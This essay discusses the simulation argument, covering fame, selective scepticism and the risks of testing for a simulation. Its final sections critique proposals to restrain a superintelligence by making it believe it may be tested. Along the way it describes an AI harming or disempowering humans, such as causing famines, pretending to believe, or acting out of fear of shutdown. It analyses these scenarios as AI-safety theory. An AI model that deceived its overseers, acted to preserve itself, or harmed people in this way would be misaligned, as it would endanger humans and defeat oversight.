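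By similar reasoning, a terrible cook who never thinks about food could conclude that she is more likely to be in a futuristic cooking show than in the early history of a civilization that later makes enough simulations of enough kinds. The cooking show needn't be her best guess overall, but it is odd for her to take it so seriously. She has let a guess about how many simulations somebody will want to run outweigh almost everything she can observe about her own life.

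### Whether famous people have more reason to worry

Hanson advised us to stay interesting to famous people, in case a simulator is playing one of them. Some famous people may suspect they are simulated because their lives are so unusual. Bostrom discusses this under the heading "What if one is Elon Musk?", where he suggests that simulators may be more interested in outstanding figures than in ordinary people. They might therefore run many partial simulations in which only a few important people are conscious. Those people would then have an extra reason to think they are simulated, though Bostrom calls this kind of reasoning murky.

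Carlsmith doubts that the extra reason amounts to much. He compares Donald Trump with a janitor in Des Moines. Suppose both think there is a 60% chance that something prevents simulations of people like us. If nothing does, they expect simulators to run 100 complete histories, each with one Trump and one janitor, and a trillion further simulations of Trump alone. The janitor's probability of being simulated is then 0.4 × 100/101, or 39.6%. Trump's is almost exactly 40%, less than half a percentage point higher.

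This depends on there being some complete histories. If simulators ran only the trillion simulations of Trump, his probability would still be about 40%, but the janitor's would be zero. Fame could therefore be important evidence if simulators neglected everyone else.

But we would need a reason to think they do. A simulator studying how a rumour spreads through a city would have more use for janitors than for presidents. If most simulations were of this kind and left out the presidents, an ordinary life would be better evidence of being simulated than a president's life would.

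Carlsmith suspects that people find the argument from fame more persuasive than they should. They may feel vaguely that a life like theirs is too unlikely in a normal world, so something strange must be going on, and they think of simulations because their friends talk about them. But any country with a president has someone who may be astonished to be president, whether or not the country is simulated. Carlsmith allows that if Trump is in a simulation, he might be able to infer something about what kind from the fact that he is Trump.

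### Trusting our evidence about computers

All this reasoning uses what we know about computers to estimate how many simulations a civilization could run. In *On the 'Simulation Argument' and Selective Scepticism* (2012), the philosopher Jonathan Birch asks why we should trust that knowledge if we might be simulated. Bostrom's argument requires us to have good evidence about the physical limits of computing but none about whether our own hands are physical or simulated. Birch finds this combination strange, since we would normally say that we know at least as much about our hands as about computers in the far future.

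In *The Simulation Argument*, an annotated list of papers on his website, Bostrom says this resembles an objection he has already answered. He answered that if we are not simulated, our evidence about computers is sound and his argument proceeds as before. If we are simulated, somebody must be able to run simulations, and he infers that nearly everyone with experiences like ours is simulated.

Birch rejects that last step. If we are simulated, we can infer that somebody was able to run at least one simulation, but not that anybody could run a great many. Our simulators might need a computer the size of a galaxy to simulate a single person. The powerful computers we expect to build don't prove otherwise, because a simulator would only have to give somebody the experience of seeing evidence for such computers, not make them work.

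He illustrates the problem with an example Bostrom uses. Suppose 60% of people carry a stretch of DNA that has no effect on them. If that is all you know, you should be 60% confident that you carry it. But suppose only people without the DNA are reliably told the true percentage. If you carry it, the 60% figure may be badly wrong, so you can't simply use it as your probability. In the same way, if only unsimulated people have reliable evidence about computers, we can't use that evidence to calculate the chance that we are simulated.

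This is a good objection to putting a precise number on the simulation hypothesis, though it doesn't show that we are not simulated. How serious it is depends on what simulators want. Historians simulating their own past would try to copy their own physics, so our evidence about computers would be roughly right. Birch points out that other simulators might enjoy giving people laws of physics that allow far more computing than their own. He accepts that Bostrom's argument would work if we had reason to think that simulated people's evidence about computing was generally as good as unsimulated people's, but he sees no such reason. If simulators were interested in their ancestors, we would have one. Assuming that they are therefore supports the argument in two ways, because it gives us reason to expect many simulated people and to trust our evidence about how many there could be.

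The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz, in *Are we living in a computer simulation?*, is more dismissive. He gives simulation a low initial probability because it adds an unnecessary layer of reality. He also thinks that most programs that generate experiences would generate chaotic ones, so our orderly experiences are evidence against simulation. Someone might reply that simulators would want their people's experiences to be orderly, but Schwarz asks why we are entitled to any views about their aims before we have evidence. His question is fair, but his claim about most programs has a similar problem. A program picked at random might well produce chaos, but we can't assume that simulators pick their programs at random any more than we can assume that they like order.

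### What ordinary study can tell us

Bostrom doesn't think people who believe they are simulated should change their lives very much. He recommends that they brush their teeth, get enough sleep and be kind to people and animals. He writes that our best guide to how the simulators have set up our world is "the standard empirical study of the universe we see". Any further changes to our beliefs should be small, because we have so little confidence in our ability to understand posthumans.

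Birch's objection has less force against what we learn by studying our own world. Someone can learn the rules of a computer game by playing it, without knowing what machine it runs on or why anybody wrote it. We can likewise learn that bread feeds us and that bridges need supports, even if we can't learn anything about the simulators' physics. Neither ordinary study nor a guess about the simulators' motives can guarantee that they won't change the rules tomorrow.

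Using physics to detect the simulators is harder. Silas Beane and two colleagues proposed checking the directions of high-energy cosmic rays for a pattern that might appear if somebody were simulating space on a regular grid. Bostrom replies that advanced simulators would have little reason to use such a crude and wasteful method. So failing to find the pattern would be evidence against one way of running a simulation, but very little evidence against simulation in general.

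He is also sceptical of people who say they have seen glitches in the world. Humans misremember, hallucinate and lie, so we should expect such reports even if nobody is simulating us. Simulators able to create our world could presumably also correct any real glitch, or edit the memories of anyone who noticed it.

### Whether it is safe to find out

Some people think we should avoid experiments that might reveal that we live in a simulation. Greene's reason, as Bostrom reports it, is that simulators may be studying how unsimulated civilizations develop. People who discovered they were simulated would start to behave differently from unsimulated people. The simulation would then be less useful, and the simulators might shut it down.

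After The New York Times published this advice, Scott Alexander disagreed with it in *Don't Fear The Simulators* on Slate Star Codex. He argues that anybody who can simulate billions of people can easily run a program to watch them. The program would detect the experiment long before it took place, since the plans had appeared in America's largest newspaper, and could make the results look normal. He adds that the simulators have probably run many other worlds where people tried this, and have probably wondered whether they are simulated themselves, so they can't be alarmed when one of their civilizations asks the same question.

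The last point doesn't fully answer Greene. An unsimulated civilization would also ask whether it was simulated, and might do the experiment, but it wouldn't get a positive result. Simulators could therefore tolerate any amount of philosophical discussion and still end a world that got a positive result. Bostrom makes the same distinction, which is why he sees no danger in discussing the simulation argument but would rather nobody carried out a decisive experiment.

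Alexander's case is stronger if the simulators fake the results, but then he has to assume that they are watching and want to keep our world going. One of his readers, who had run hundreds of thousands of simulations in graduate school and thrown most of them away, suggested that our simulator might be a graduate student who isn't watching. She might have a few automatic checks that end a run when something goes wrong. If one of those checks detects people who know they are simulated, we would be safer not finding out whether we are.

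Another reader proposed that the simulation might be a test of whether we can work it out, with a huge reward if we do. In that case we should do every experiment we can think of. We have no evidence for choosing between a careful guardian, a busy student and an examiner, and each gives us a reason to behave differently. Alexander's conclusion that we should stop worrying is still sensible, because a fear that depends on one of these characters shouldn't much influence what physicists do.

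### Hoping that an AI will behave in case it is being watched

Bostrom suggested in his original paper that simulators might reward or punish us, perhaps by moral standards. Nobody could be sure of living in the unsimulated world, so everyone would have a reason to behave well. Some people hope that the same uncertainty would restrain a superintelligence.

A superintelligence might surround the Sun with machinery to collect its energy. By Yudkowsky's figure, leaving a gap so that sunlight could still reach the Earth would lose it about 4.5 × 10^-10 of that energy, or less than one part in two billion. *Alignment by default*, an online post, argues that the superintelligence would leave the gap because it would assign a higher probability than this to being in a simulation built to test whether it would spare its creators.

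An AI might later find evidence that its world was real. The post replies that a good test would be designed to catch an AI that behaved well only until it found such evidence, because an AI in the real world would find some. An AI that wanted to pass would therefore decide in advance to ignore the evidence.

The assumption here is that the simulators want AIs to be merciful. But developers also want to know how well an AI does its work, and one commenter imagined simulators who reward the AI that uses the Earth most efficiently. Others suggested that the simulators might be testing characters for a video game, or might be a more powerful AI looking for the best way to get rid of humanity.

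Suppose that passing any of these tests is worth as much to the AI as its whole income. If the only possible test is of mercy, with a probability of one in a million, then sparing us is worth more than 2,000 times what the AI gives up to do it. But if a test of efficiency is just as likely, the two cancel out, and the AI has no reason to give up even that tiny amount. If the test of efficiency is twice as likely as the test of mercy, the AI has a strong reason to use the Earth for something else. The argument looks promising because the AI gives up so little by sparing us, but that hardly matters once both tests are included.

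The post's author replied that hardly anybody would build a simulation to reward an AI for killing its creators. Deaths would nearly always be a side effect of pursuing some other goal, and an AI could avoid them while giving up almost nothing. This is the best reason to expect the two probabilities to differ. The argument holds if the simulator is mildly interested in efficiency, but not if it rewards only the most efficient AI. And an AI that cared only about the unsimulated world, like the paperclip maker that values only real paperclips, wouldn't mind failing the test.

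### Choosing a motive for its effects

Habdank (2026) makes a more elaborate proposal in *A testable framework for AI alignment*. He wants developers to train AI systems to believe in what he calls "Simulation Theology", though he doesn't ask anybody to accept it as true. He cites research in which religious belief seems to restrain people with psychopathic traits, and hopes that belief in an all-seeing simulator could do the same for an AI.

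In this worldview, the simulator is a powerful "optimizer" that needs independent minds for missions too far away to supervise. It trains them as engineers now train robots, by running many simulated lives (ours) and combining what they learn in a shared network. If an AI killed us, enslaved us or made us all alike, the training would be worthless, and the optimizer might intervene or shut the simulation down. A shutdown would also destroy the AI, so an AI that wanted to survive would take care of us.

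Habdank lists ten parts of the worldview and explains what each is for. For example, people must have free will so that the AI won't coerce them, and the optimizer must be unable to use AIs for its missions so that AIs won't try to take our place. He therefore chooses the simulator's motives for the behaviour they would produce in the AI, and an AI clever enough to be dangerous might notice this.

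It might draw other conclusions from the same story. The optimizer wants people to develop "resilience under adversity" and devotion to a mission in isolation. An AI that took this seriously could decide that we have become too comfortable and cause famines to make us more resilient. The comparison with robots also suggests a different simulator, because engineers run these simulations to train machines. An AI could more naturally conclude that it was the trainee and that people were part of the exercise. It would then have no special reason to protect us, unless it thought the exercise was about protecting people.

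Habdank hopes that an AI will see humanity's survival through so many dangers as evidence for the optimizer. But anyone who can consider the question belongs to a species that has survived, with or without help. Our survival is therefore weak evidence that somebody is protecting us, and even weaker evidence about their motives.

Habdank also wants the AI to be uncertain about exactly what the optimizer is aiming for, so that it won't try to exploit the system. Yet the AI must be confident that the aim requires free and varied human lives. He admits that inferences about the optimizer's goals may be wrong, and that an AI might only pretend to believe. He proposes testing this by training models on the worldview and measuring how often they deceive people, but he reports no results. Such tests could show whether the belief improves a model's behaviour, but they would be weaker evidence about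 a superintelligence that had time to think of other simulators.

In *AI creation and the cosmic host*, Bostrom treats a similar idea more cautiously. He thinks that we are probably not alone in the cosmos, and that the preferences of a "cosmic host" may dominate it. This host might include simulators, other superintelligences or a god. He recommends humility towards it, and suggests that we may have both moral and selfish reasons to build a superintelligence that would respect its norms.

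Building an AI to suit the host requires us to know what the host wants, though humility does not. The online post *What can we say about the cosmic host* objects that the idea rests on poorly supported assumptions about what advanced AIs and aliens would want and whether they would come to think alike. A host might welcome a newcomer that tried to fit in. But if it was running our world to see what civilizations do when left alone, it would learn less from one that built its AI to please the host.
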